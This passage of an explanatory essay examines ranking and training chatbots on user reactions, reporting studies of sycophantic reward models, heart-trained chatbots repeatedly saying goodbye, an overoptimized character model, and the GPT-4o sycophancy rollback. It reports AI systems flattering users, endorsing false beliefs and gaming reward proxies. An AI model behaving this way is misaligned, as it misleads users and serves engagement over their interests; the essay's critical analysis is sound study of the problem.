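The ranker did poorly when most candidates were sycophantic. The team collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prompted the generator to agree with them. They then ranked 4,096 replies to each with a reward model. For the hardest misconceptions, the top-ranked reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a ranker that always chose a truthful reply when one was available. There was a truthful reply to choose for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, but the reward model picked one only about a third of the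 time.

More human ratings of the same kind might not help much. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves.

These models are now old, and newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the word "sycophancy" implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues analysed. When one reply agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't sycophantic.

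When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the more agreeable reply was behind by 2 points. How much a ranker favors flattery may therefore depend a lot on who rates the replies and what they think their task is.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that flattery can come from sources other than human ratings. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user right before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This could affect systems that infer objectives from a personal history, because a record of what someone is trying to do may also reveal what they want to hear. In a smaller experiment, the team had a language model turn values such as supportiveness into grading criteria, then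 trained a small model on them. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played those values down.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

Two more recent projects at Meta used reactions to train chatbots rather than to rank replies for the user. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's assistant can add to a message. During training, the system generated four replies to a prompt, selected one with the help of reward models, and updated the chatbot to write more like it. The team gave the heart prediction different weights alongside helpfulness and safety:

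| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. Chai's continuation label would have penalised those goodbyes. Two plausible measures of user satisfaction therefore reward opposite behaviours, prolonging the conversation and ending it, and neither measures whether the user got what they came for.

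Hearts are also rare. Users gave them to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The other 99.9% may have pleased or annoyed people who never use hearts.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To choose training examples, the researchers generated several replies to each real message and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. They tried predicting five user reactions and used two for this step, a thumbs-up and whether the user would write back within ten minutes. Because such signals were noisy, the main score came from trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging the replies were.

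Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception, version 12, was overoptimized. One of the reward models preferred version 12's replies 71% of the time, well above the usual range, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This guards against errors in the reward model, but it doesn't help users if engagement is the wrong objective.

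In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. The update involved how OpenAI trained the model, not ranking several replies at the time of use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

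Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. A test based on approval was very unlikely to catch the problem, because the model's replies were too focused on winning approval.

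Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief in the question. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a high score would not show that a reply is accurate.

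### The value of behavioural signals

Behavioural signals cost almost nothing to collect, and having more of them helps. At Chai, training the ranker on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the ranker ten times as large added 5. The signals also come from the people who use the product. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities.

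Behaviour can also reveal what people don't say. Someone may give a reply four stars out of politeness, or say in a survey that they want blunt criticism and then replace every blunt reply. Predictions of behaviour can also be accurate. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users actually gave hearts.

But that correlation only shows that the model predicts hearts well. We need separate evidence that hearts indicate a benefit to users, and the evidence so far mostly links hearts to other behaviour. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week, which is another measure of engagement. A user who replaces every blunt reply may have discovered what they really want, or may be avoiding something they would later be glad to have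 heard, and the click doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Position* (2026), a position paper on optimising models for well-being, describes a related problem with approval. A distressed user may need emotional support, but if raters reward affirmation, a model can also learn to endorse the user's interpretation of events. A thumbs-up for a comforting reply doesn't show whether the user valued the comfort or the agreement.

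Behavioural signals are still useful. A retry is good evidence that someone didn't want a particular reply, and a burst of thumbs-down ratings can expose a fault that testers missed. But these signals seem better suited to finding bad replies than to defining the best one. Chai's star ratings offer some support for this. Rankers trained to avoid one-star or two-star replies lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while the one trained to seek four stars lengthened them by only about 1%. To learn whether people benefit, a company would have to ask some of them later, when the mood of the conversation has passed. Irvine, Han, Nie and their colleagues don't report doing so.

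### Who sets the objective and who can see it

Users supply the reactions, but the operator decides which ones count, what they mean and how much weight to give them. Irvine and colleagues say that companies often want to optimise retention. At Chai, longer conversations also bring free users closer to the daily limit, which gives them a reason to pay. The operator's and user's interests overlap when people return because they enjoy the app, but diverge when the most helpful reply would end the conversation or tell the user something unwelcome.

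Suppose that someone writes late at night that they will quit their job tomorrow and asks the chatbot to agree. The system generates four replies (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Chance the user writes back | Chance of a heart | Value to the user a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agrees and asks how the boss will react | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B. Congratulates them and says good night | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
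| C. Asks how long their savings would last | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| D. Suggests deciding in the morning | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

A ranker that predicts whether the user will keep writing picks A, and one that predicts hearts picks B. Reply C would have helped most, but the user never learns it existed. A user who gets A will probably take it for the chatbot's view of their plan, when the ranker chose it from four replies as the most likely to keep them writing. Asking for another reply may not help, because the same ranker can choose that one too.

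This kind of influence is hard to spot in the replies themselves, because the generator could have written any of them without a ranker. If a quarter of its drafts endorse the plan and the ranker always ranks endorsements highest, best-of-4 sampling returns an endorsement 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). To detect the change, someone would need the discarded drafts, or many conversations with and without the ranker. The operator can get both, but users and outside researchers usually can't.

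The operator learns only how people react to the replies they see. If a ranker wrongly gives low scores to gentle disagreement, users rarely see any, so their reactions can't correct the mistake. Irvine and colleagues plan to retrain the chatbot and the ranker in turn on the latest conversations, which could reinforce such errors. Sending a randomly chosen candidate in a small share of turns would provide some of the missing reactions, though a few replies would be worse.

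Without this information, users have to guess the objective. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users thought ChatGPT's sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Only about 0.05% of the discussion named training on human feedback as the main cause. OpenAI's account doesn't support the idea that it made GPT-4o flatter people on purpose, but users couldn't check this. OpenAI also admits that it didn't announce the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

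Poppins shows its objective and lets people edit it, though they tend to accept what it suggests. An objective learned from millions of reactions is harder to display because it exists only in the weights of a reward model. A company could still explain in one sentence that it picks the reply most likely to make people write back. It could also let users see the other candidate replies or choose a different ranker.

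The experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that giving users such a choice need not be hard, since a short request for honesty changed which replies the ranker scored highest. If a ranker's input includes the whole conversation, a user who types the same request might get some of the same effect, though the team didn't test this. An operator could just as easily add a hidden request for agreement to the ranker's input, and the user would still see one ordinary reply.
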